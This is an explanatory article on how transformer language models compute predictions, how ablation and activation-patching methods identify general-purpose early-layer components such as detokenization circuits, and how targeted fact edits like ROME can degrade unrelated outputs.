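# General-purpose components in early layers of language models and the side effects of targeted edits

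## How a language model builds a prediction, and what a targeted edit changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Almost all such models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Their behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. Some parts of the stack seem to matter for one kind of task, while others, the general-purpose components, seem to matter for nearly everything the model does. A developer who wants to correct one outdated fact would rather change a few weights than retrain the model. But if the model also uses those weights for unrelated text, the correction can make other answers worse.

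### One sentence through a transformer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle", to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. It is small by present standards, but much of the research on editing relies on it and on GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion weights.

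A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. "Needle" becomes "Need" and "le", so the prompt has seven tokens. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Each token has an embedding, which is a list of numbers (1,600 in GPT-2 XL). Training gives similar embeddings to tokens that appear in similar contexts. GPT-2 XL adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The embedding of "Need" is the same in every sentence, so nothing yet marks it as part of a landmark's name.

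The layers then change these lists step by step. The running list at one token position is the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and one MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"). With layers counted from 0, the stream $h$ at position $i$ changes in layer $\ell$ as follows:

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding, $a$ is the sum of what the attention heads produce and $m$ is what the MLP block produces.

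An attention head moves information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a head as taking in the streams at the current and earlier positions, weighting them, and adding the result to the stream at the current position. At the token "le", a head can add information from "Space" and "Need". A head can't use later tokens, so the stream at "Space" never contains information from "downtown".

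An MLP block transforms each position separately:

$$m = W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

The input $x$ is the stream after a rescaling step. The first matrix produces one number for each of the block's neurons. There are usually about four times as many neurons as coordinates in the stream. The function $\sigma$ suppresses most of the negative numbers. The second matrix, the down-projection, turns the resulting numbers into a vector that the block adds to the stream.

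After the last layer, the model uses only the stream at the final token, "downtown". It converts that vector into a score for every vocabulary entry, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" after a similar prompt ending "is in the city of". Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The", "Space", "Need" and "le" reduced that probability to 0.001, so the model could not produce the answer from the rest of the prompt alone.

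Researchers partly understand how a model gets from a name to an answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the answer "Apple". Early MLP blocks add many facts about the subject to the stream at the subject's last token. When the researchers took the stream at the last token of "Iron Man" in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL and converted it into vocabulary scores, as if it were the final layer, they found "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark" near the top. Meanwhile, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt. Attention heads in upper layers then copy the matching attribute from the subject to that token, a pattern the researchers observed in about 70% of predictions.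 When they blocked attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%.

Meng and colleagues also found that MLP blocks at the subject's last token were decisive, but placed the important ones in the middle layers. The two groups therefore differ somewhat on depth, which matters for any claim about early layers.

### Why an addition to the stream can reach far

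Components add to the residual stream and do not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore described the stream as a communication channel: whatever a component writes there stays until a later one writes something that cancels it. Adding up the updates for all $L$ layers gives

$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

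*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) uses the same description, calling the stream the only channel through which components in different layers and positions affect one another.

If a head in layer 0 adds a vector $u$ to the stream, every later component at that position receives $h + u$ instead of $h$. How much a later component responds depends on the direction of $u$, meaning its pattern across the stream's coordinates. Elhage and colleagues express the connection between two components as the product $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$, where $W_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix the earlier component writes with and $W_{\text{in}}$ is the matrix the later one reads with, even when many layers lie between them. If the product is close to zero, the later component hardly responds to what the earlier one wrote. Otherwise its output changes, which in turn changes the stream that the components after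 it read.

A component's layer determines how many other components a change to it can affect. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studies GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. A head in layer 0 comes before the MLP block in its own layer and all 143 components in the eleven layers above. A head in layer 11 comes before only that layer's MLP block. Later components don't necessarily use a head's output, and a model could in principle have early heads whose output is hardly used at all.

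Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Components therefore have to share directions, so a change along one direction is likely to affect more than one of the components that read from the stream.

Some current models depart from this outline. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, replaces the single MLP in each block of older designs with many small MLPs, or "experts", and a router sends each token to a few of them (DeepSeek, 2026). In the first few blocks, a fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts, whatever the context. This fits the idea that early layers mostly process tokens one by one, but because designers chose this routing, it is weak evidence about what other models learn in training. DeepSeek-V4 also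 widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixes them between layers. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. Most experiments on editing use smaller models that follow the older design.

### Components, circuits and edits

A *component* is any part of the model that an experimenter can switch off or replace individually, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron. Researchers often name heads by layer and number, so 0.1 is head 1 in layer 0. *Early layers* are roughly the first fifth of a model's layers, which means layers 0 to 9 in GPT-2 XL, 0 to 5 in GPT-J, and 0 and 1 in GPT-2 small.

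*Ablation* means replacing a component's output with zero, an average or its value on another input to see what depends on that component. When Lan and colleagues ablated head 0.1 in GPT-2 small, the model's performance at continuing simple series fell by 44% on numerals, 52% on months and 79% on number words.

A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections that accounts for how a model does one task. In the circuit Lan and colleagues propose for these series, heads 1.5 and 4.4 pick out the members of the series, head 7.11 carries that information to the last token, and head 9.1 and the layer 9 MLP block produce the next member.

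A *general-purpose component* is one whose removal harms many unrelated tasks, and harms them more than removing a random set of the same size and kind. The comparison is needed because removing enough of any model makes it worse. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) drew the same number of heads and MLP blocks at random from outside the circuit as a control. In Llama-3.2-3B, they found 17 components that belong to the circuits of all six tasks they tried, which range from addition to school science questions. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are heads, one of which is in layer 4 and directs most of its attention to the marker that opens the text. These 17 are good candidates for general-purpose components, but belonging to many circuits doesn't prove that each one is needed.

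*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to an even choice among ten tokens. In one experiment in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), the model started with a perplexity of 9.80. After 1,000 edits with the method AlphaEdit, three runs with different random seeds ended at 15.31, 30.70 and 1,766.24. In the last run, the model had more or less lost the ability to predict text.

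A *targeted edit* is a deliberate change to a few weights, meant to alter one fact or behaviour and leave the rest alone. In its strictest form, given in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026), the goal is for the edited model to return the new answer to one query and exactly the old answer to every other. This is too strict if taken literally, because an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris should also change the answer to a paraphrase such as "The Space Needle stands in the city of". Researchers therefore usually test the prompt itself, paraphrases of it, and neighbouring facts that should stay the same, such as the location of another Seattle landmark.

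Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, makes this kind of edit by changing one matrix, the down-projection in layer 17 (counting from 0) of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. After the change, the vector that represents the Space Needle retrieves "Paris" at that layer. But the model applies the same matrix at every token of every text, so the edit is also present when the text is unrelated to the Space Needle.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

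Do some early components do work that the model needs for nearly every input? If so, is it risky to edit their weights, or weights elsewhere that write to or read from the same directions of the residual stream?

People often conflate three claims about a component: that it is necessary for many tasks, that it is in an early layer, and that editing it does broad harm. Any of these can be true without the others.

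Testing whether a component is necessary across tasks means ablating it on unrelated tasks and comparing the effect with that of a matched random control. Testing whether such components are early means comparing their depth with that of components in general. In GPT-2 small, head 0.1, which is in the first layer, matters for all three kinds of series (numerals, number words and months). But the MLP block in layer 9 also matters for all three, and Lan and colleagues report that ablating it reduces performance by more than 90%. Head 1.5, in the second layer, matters for numerals and number words, but they list no effect for months. The three tasks are closely related, so these results don't show that any of these components is general-purpose. Li and Subramani compared less similar tasks in five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters. The circuits of heads and MLP blocks overlapped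 heavily across tasks, yet most of their components were in the later layers. Wide use alone therefore doesn't show that a component is early.

Testing the claim about harm requires making edits and measuring their effects on unrelated text, ideally in comparison with edits of the same size elsewhere. Lan and colleagues expect an edit to one circuit to affect others that share its parts. This is plausible, but ablation cannot confirm it, because ablation removes everything a component writes, whereas an edit leaves the component in place and changes its response to some inputs more than others. A model might fail completely without a certain MLP block and still tolerate a small change to it. It might also perform well enough without another block, but break when an edit causes that block to write a very large vector into the residual stream.

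The usual editing sites are at or past the edge of the early layers. Layer 17 of GPT-2 XL is well past the first fifth of the model's layers, and ROME's default in GPT-J, the sixth layer (layer 5, counting from 0), is at the edge of the first fifth.

Another reason for caution about predicting an edit's effects from what a component does is that a similar inference has already failed. ROME's designers chose its layer with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt, restores one part of the normal computation, and checks whether the right answer returns. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing results predict the success of edits, using 652 facts in GPT-J. At ROME's default layer, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised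 that to only 94.8%. Datta and colleagues found that causal tracing also failed to pick the best layer in other models. On a set of biographical facts, edits at layers chosen by tracing produced the requested answer with an accuracy of 0.69 in GPT-2 XL and 0.68 in Gemma3-12B, while edits at the best single layer found by trial reached 0.83 and 0.85. Both studies mainly measured whether edits worked, so they don't establish how much damage an edit does in each layer.

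## How ablation and patching show what a component is needed for

To test whether a model relies on a component, researchers replace the component's output while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged, and measure how the predictions change. The result depends heavily on the replacement. In one comparison on GPT-2 small, replacing a component's output with zeros typically did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with a well-chosen constant.

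### Ablation: removing what a component writes

An ablation takes two runs over the same prompts, one with the intact model and one with a component's output replaced. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that rises as predictions get worse, the damage is

$$\Delta = \mathcal{L}(\text{ablated model}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{intact model})$$

*Zero ablation* replaces the component's output with zeros, so the component adds nothing to the residual stream. *Mean ablation* replaces the output with its average over many prompts. This keeps the part of the output that is the same for every prompt and removes the part that varies, so the damage shows how much the model needs the component's response to this particular text. *Resample ablation* uses the component's output from another, randomly chosen prompt, which is a value the component does produce but carries information about the wrong text.

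These replacements can do harm in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later components would have used. Spoofing inserts a misleading value, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or may clash with what other components have written, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training. Only harm from deletion shows that the model needed the component's information.

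To keep spoofing as small as possible, Li and Janson propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces the output with the single constant vector $a^*$ that does the least damage over a set of prompts $\mathcal{D}$:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction and $M_A(x,a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ outputs $a$. No formula gives $a^*$, so researchers search for it. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the search starts at the mean and takes up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent, stopping early if the loss on held-out prompts no longer improves. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than $a^*$. Even if the replacement is drawn at random, its expected damage is an average of the damage done by each constant, and an average can't be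 lower than the smallest value in it.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small with a task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. All four methods remove all the information the component provided about the prompt, so the difference must come from spoofing. Almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing the median component was therefore not caused by losing information about the prompt.

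This way of counting can miss what a general-purpose component does. Suppose a component writes almost the same vector on every prompt, and later layers fail without it. Mean ablation and optimal ablation would both put that vector back and show no damage. Li and Janson's definition counts the failure under zero ablation as spoofing, because a constant carries no information about the prompt. But the component's function may be to supply that constant, and only zero ablation would reveal this.

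### Activation patching: swapping values between two prompts

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates it with the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the right answer is "John". The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and stores every activation, then runs it on the corrupted prompt, overwrites one activation with its stored value, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The experimenter then checks how far the answer has moved from "John" towards "Mary", usually by subtracting the score for "John" from the score for "Mary".

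Nanda patched the whole residual stream at one position in GPT-2 small. Until about layer 7, the decisive information was at the third name, where the two prompts differ. During layers 7 and 8, it moved to the last token of the prompt.

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run shows whether that activation is *sufficient* to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run shows whether the clean one was *necessary*. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, restoring one head's clean activation brings the answer back, but corrupting only one head leaves the answer intact. If both heads are required, corrupting either one destroys the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

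Patching can miss general-purpose components. Nanda points out that a model runs many circuits on an IOI prompt besides the one that picks the name. Some recognize that the text is English, some assemble word fragments into names, and some predict that a name comes next. These circuits do the same work on both prompts, so swapping their activations changes nothing. This is intended when the goal is to isolate the IOI circuit, but it means that a component can score zero in a patching experiment even if the model can't do without it.

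In the first layers, patching can also mislead in the opposite direction. Nanda's two prompts differ only at the third name, so at first the residual stream differs only at that token. Any component that carries that word's identity to the rest of the model will score high, as it would for any pair of prompts that differ in one word. A high score for a layer 0 component may therefore mean only that the changed word passed through it.

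### Fast estimates from gradients

Patching needs a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give an idea of the cost: in Chinchilla 70B, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once. For component $c$, clean prompt $x$ and corrupted prompt $x'$, the estimate is

$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

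where $a_c$ is the component's activation and $L$ is the measure of the answer. The gradient $\partial L/\partial a_c$ is the slope: it gives the change in $L$ for a tiny change in the activation. Multiplying the slope by the distance between the two activations predicts the effect of the full swap, provided that the slope stays roughly the same along the way. The method takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together. By Nanda's estimate, this is 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a prompt of 100 tokens.

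The slope often doesn't stay the same. It can be close to zero at the starting point even though $L$ changes steeply further on. *EAP-IG*, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, therefore averages the slope over $m$ points on the straight line between the two prompts' embeddings, $z'$ (corrupted) and $z$ (clean):

$$\hat{e}_c^{\,\text{IG}} = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

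Li and Subramani used five points.

*Relevance patching*, or RelP, keeps the attribution-patching formula but changes how the backward pass computes the slope. It treats the attention weights and the factor that rescales the stream before each component as constants, and each neuron's activation function as multiplication by a fixed number. This removes much of the noise that builds up over many layers. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared both methods' estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

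All three estimates multiply by the difference between a component's activations on the two prompts. Like patching, they therefore miss any component that behaves identically on both, giving it a score of zero.

### Necessity, specificity and overlap

To turn component scores into circuits, Li and Subramani took 1,000 prompts per task and kept the top-scoring 10% of components for each prompt. In their main setting, a task's circuit $S$ consists of the components that were kept on at least half of the prompts. They then zero-ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

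Their measure of necessity compares this with a random control set $C$ from outside the circuit, matched in heads and MLP blocks:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(C) - \text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\varnothing)}$$

Here $\text{acc}(C)$ and $\text{acc}(S)$ are the accuracies after ablating the control and the circuit, and $\text{acc}(\varnothing)$ is the accuracy of the intact model. A value near zero means the circuit matters no more than a random set. Matching by type is important because an MLP block usually has far more weights than a head.

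Such a control isn't always available. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG circuits include an average of 20 to 24 of them. This leaves an average of two to six blocks outside the circuit, too few for a true match, so the necessity figures for this model need some caution.

Necessity doesn't show whether a circuit belongs to one task in particular. For that, Li and Subramani define the *specificity gap*. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit of task $B$, and let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of tasks. Then

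$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If the gap is near zero, removing another task's circuit hurts task $A$ as much as removing its own. To measure how similar two circuits are, they use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one:

$$J(S^A, S^B) = \frac{|S^A \cap S^B|}{|S^A \cup S^B|}$$

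An example with invented numbers shows how these measures work together. Suppose that X, an MLP block in layer 0, is in the circuit for addition. Ablating X cuts accuracy on addition from 90% to 30%, while ablating another randomly chosen MLP block cuts it only to 84%. The necessity of X for addition is therefore (84 − 30) / 90 = 0.60. This result alone doesn't show that X does arithmetic, so the experimenter tries two more tasks.

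| Task (all numbers invented) | Intact model | Random MLP block ablated | Block X ablated | Necessity of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 90% | 84% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Completing names | 80% | 76% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Science questions | 60% | 57% | 27% | 0.50 |

Block X turns out to be about as necessary for names and science questions as for addition.

Now suppose that each task's circuit consists of X and two attention heads that no other circuit contains. Ablating the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 62 points, while ablating the names circuit lowers it by 58 and ablating the science circuit lowers it by 60. The specificity gap is 62 − 59 = 3 points, so the addition circuit is barely specific to addition. Yet any two of these circuits share only one component out of five, a Jaccard index of 0.2. Low overlap therefore doesn't show that two tasks depend on different parts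 of the model, because ablating a single shared component can cause nearly all of the damage. To find which components cause the drop, the experimenter has to ablate X and the two heads separately.

### Why damage in early layers is hard to interpret

In the example, the drop after ablating X might still not mean that X computes something useful. Zeroing an MLP block in layer 0 changes the stream that every later layer reads, so those layers receive inputs that never occurred in training and may not handle them sensibly. The rescaling step makes this worse, because when a large vector disappears from the stream, everything else in it becomes relatively larger.

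Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, state that a drop in performance after zero ablation doesn't by itself show whether the part was important or the activations were out of distribution. They consider mean ablation less harmful but not safe. For instance, if a coordinate is always either −1 or +1, its mean can be 0, a value the later layers have never received.

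Nanda describes the first MLP block in GPT-2 small, MLP0, as largely an extension of the embedding. Later layers use its output where one would expect them to use the token embeddings. Zeroing MLP0 is therefore close to deleting the input words. Nanda notes that zeroing the input tokens would also destroy performance but would reveal little.

Measurements in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) fit this picture. The paper distinguishes a layer's *direct effect*, which is what its output contributes straight to the final scores, from its *total effect*, which also includes every change it causes in later layers. In a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so the harm came almost entirely through later layers. Those layers may have lacked information they needed, received inputs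 they couldn't process, or both.

It's uncertain how much this distorts comparisons between early and late layers. Li and Janson's median covers GPT-2 small's components at all depths, so it doesn't establish that spoofing is worse in early layers, although the model's structure gives good reason to expect it. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation, and the accuracy drops had a correlation of 0.97 with those from zero ablation. Their findings about whole circuits therefore probably don't depend on that choice. The correlation is weaker evidence about a single early component, because their circuits usually contain dozens of components, and removing that many at once does severe damage with either method.

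### When later layers make up for the loss

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. McGrath and colleagues ran their 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and recorded how the direct effects of all later layers changed. For most layers and prompts, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

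When the researchers ablated a layer, later layers compensated. On one prompt, ablating attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the right answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks also compensated. They normally lower the score of the leading answer, but they lowered it less when that answer had lost support. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

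The Chinchilla model compensates even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. Dropout, one earlier explanation for why models learn to compensate, therefore can't be the full explanation.

In the middle of the model, the compensation was closely tied to a layer's direct effect. This was not true in early layers, where ablation still did great damage overall. Comparing layers at different depths is therefore difficult, because unfamiliar inputs may exaggerate the importance of early components, while compensation hides part of the importance of middle ones. Both errors would make the components a model depends on look more concentrated in the early layers than they are.

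### Where the gradient estimates fail

Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which attribution patching, a fast estimate of patching effects, overlooks important components. One occurs in attention. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change has almost no effect, so the slope is close to zero even if the full swap would completely redirect the head's attention.

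The other error in these estimates arises when a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. If they are +10 and −9, the true total is +1, but overestimating the size of the second by about 11% brings the estimate to zero. Early components act mostly through later layers, so there are more opportunities for such errors. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates only to rank candidates, then checking the top ones with real activation patching.

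In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that attribution patching works well for the outputs of heads and most layers, but badly for the full residual stream and MLP0. The method uses a linear approximation that assumes a small change, but early outputs make up a large share of the stream. Nanda also suspects that an output that stands in for the token embedding takes a separate value for each token, and that a linear approximation poorly predicts the effect of switching between these values. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues saw the same failure at MLP0 and found that RelP came much closer to the true effects there.

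Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in attribution patching's estimates to how the rest of the network responds to a swap, rather than to the component itself. In models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, the error on the five most important components was 15–22% of the full range of true effects on indirect object identification (IOI) and 42–69% on factual recall, the kind of task that targeted edits usually aim at. In GPT-2, attention head 4.11 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate.

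The results don't support blaming early layers alone. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 is outside the early layers, which are only layers 0 and 1. In Pythia-410M, the estimates were least reliable in layers 11 to 15, near the middle.

Better estimation methods can still produce different circuits. When Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and RelP to the same task in the same model, the two circuits had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. EAP-IG also selected more components from earlier layers than RelP did, so conclusions about how early the shared components lie can depend on the method used.

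### What a sound test requires

The most direct test for a general-purpose component is to ablate it alone on unrelated tasks and on ordinary text. This is practical for heads and MLP blocks, since the models Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 of them. Gradient scores can help narrow down hundreds of thousands of neurons, but they miss components that do the same thing on both of the prompts being compared, so a low score shouldn't rule a component out.

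The random control should consist of many draws. For an MLP block, the experimenter can ablate every other MLP block in turn. A claim about early layers also needs a comparison with components at the same depth. If ablating any component in layer 0 does similar harm, the component's position may explain the damage better than what it computes.

The experimenter should also use several replacement values. Damage that persists under resample and optimal ablation is good evidence that the model needs the information about the text that the component writes. If the damage appears only under zero ablation, it suggests that later layers rely on a constant vector being in the stream, whether or not that vector serves a purpose. If removing a component does little harm, the experimenter still has to remove it together with its likely substitutes before concluding that the model does not need it.

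## Turning tokens into words and names in the first layers

Tokens often don't match whole words, let alone the names of people and places. Before a model can use what it learned in training about the Space Needle, it has to combine "Space", "Need" and "le". Researchers call this step *detokenization*, and it is the best-understood general function of the early layers. The first layer seems to add information to each token's vector separately, and attention heads in the next few layers then add information from neighbouring tokens.

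### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested every layer of four GPT-2 models (12 to 48 layers) and four Pythia models (24 or 32 layers), the largest with 6.9 billion weights. They either deleted a layer, leaving the residual stream unchanged at that point, or swapped it with the next one. They compared the altered model's predictions with the original's on a million tokens of varied text.

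Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic. The models spread their probability thinly over many words instead of getting stuck on one. The middle layers were far more robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, a range that can't include the first-layer results, and models with more layers held up better. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia models, but GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions after the same swap.

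The researchers treated every layer the same way, so each one serves as a control for the others. They also used ordinary text, so the harm isn't limited to one task. But a layer contains many components, and deletion is a zero ablation, which in layer 0 comes close to deleting the input. The experiment therefore shows that these models need their first layer, but not what the layer does.

### The first MLP block as part of the embedding

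Lad and colleagues infer that the whole first layer is an extension of the embedding, as Nanda describes the first MLP block in GPT-2 small. In Pythia, the design guarantees part of this. The attention heads and the MLP block of a layer run in parallel, so the MLP block in layer 0 reads the current token's embedding before any head has added information from other tokens. If $e(t_i)$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$, the stream after the first layer is

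$$h_i^{(1)} = \big[\,e(t_i) + \text{MLP}_0(e(t_i))\,\big] + a_i^{(0)}$$

Everything in the brackets depends on the token alone, because Pythia adds position information only inside its attention heads. One could therefore compute the bracketed vector once for each vocabulary entry and store the results in a table, like the embedding. In GPT-2, the MLP block runs after the heads and its input includes their output, so this description is only approximate.

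For GPT-2 small, much of the evidence comes from indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task. Of the model's twelve MLP blocks, only the one in layer 0 matters much by itself for this task. To test whether further training changes this, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained the model on more IOI sentences, then on corrupted versions that ended with a wrong name, and then on correct ones again. They patched the MLP outputs after each stage, and layer 0 was still the only block that mattered much by itself. The attention heads changed much more. Head 9.9, which normally copies the right name to the end of the sentence, lost that ability after training on sentences that ended with a random name. The model relearned the task within a few passes over correct data.

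This fits the idea of an extended embedding but doesn't prove it, because patching tends to overstate the importance of early components when the prompts differ in a name. Later MLP blocks also matter more on some tasks. Chhabra and colleagues also studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1717 to the year 17", which should continue with a later year, and found that the MLP block in layer 9 of the same model contributes heavily to the prediction.

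Layers much deeper in the model also use the first layer's output. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a technical report by the Qwen team, compares two 20-layer models, one with an ordinary residual stream and one with four parallel streams, and calculates how much of each component's input came from each earlier component. In the ordinary model, the MLP block in layer 0 supplied 0.8% of the input to attention in layer 15, and the component that mixes tokens in layer 0 supplied 2.0%. With four streams, these shares rose to 5.8% and 13.8%, above the 3% or so that each earlier component would supply in an equal split. In all five multi-stream models examined, one stream mainly carried such early outputs. Training thus tends to preserve the first layer's output when the design makes this easy. However, a component can supply a large share of the input without having a large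 effect.

### Joining fragments into words

Elhage and colleagues introduced the term "detokenization" in 2022 to describe what the first layers of a model they had trained were doing. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that they found neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out the steps by which Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, joins tokens into words. They collected 8,933 English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and fed them to the model in two pieces. If the model joined the pieces successfully, the stream at the second piece should resemble the stream at the whole word when the word is left unsplit. They measured this resemblance in layer 30 with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same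 direction.

The higher the similarity, the more often the model made the same top prediction after the split word as after the whole word. The two predictions matched 78% of the time in the fifth of words with the highest similarity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. For example, when "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts sensible continuations such as "technology", but when it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft", apparently because it treats "d" as the start of a new word.

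To separate the roles of attention and the MLP block, Busigin and Pinter built thousands of word pairs in which the pieces of one word joined well and those of the other joined badly. In 6,409 pairs, the words shared their second piece. For example, "po" + "or" reached a similarity of 0.91, but "err" + "or" only 0.48. The model receives the same token "or" both times, so the difference must come from the first piece, through attention. Patching the second piece before layer 1 (the second layer) had no effect. Copying the output of attention in layer 1 from the good word into the bad one moved the stream 53% of the way towards the good word. Three of the layer's heads (24, 27 and 28) accounted for most of this.

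The other 6,254 pairs shared their first piece, as "folder" and "food" do when both are split after "fo". For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the layer 1 MLP block's output closed 53%. Attention thus brings a signal about the first piece to the second, and the MLP block combines that signal with the second piece.

Attention in layer 1 does this mainly for word fragments. On a measure suited to both split words and ordinary phrases, the same patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", which don't have to become one word.

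Ablation supports the idea that layer 0 has a separate role. Zeroing the output of the layer 1 MLP block at the second piece lowered the average similarity from 0.95 to 0.78. Zeroing the layer 0 MLP block lowered it by a comparable amount, even though layer 0 had moved no useful information from the first piece. Beyond layer 3, zeroing an MLP block had almost no effect.

Researchers disagree about whether the MLP blocks look up a stored word or compute one. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that models pull word representations from their MLP blocks before those representations appear in the stream at the word's last token. Busigin and Pinter reject a discrete lookup. When they turned the layer 1 MLP output up gradually from zero to its normal strength, the similarity rose smoothly. But this test doesn't rule out a lookup, because they scaled the output after the block had computed it.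 A stored vector would probably fade in just as smoothly.

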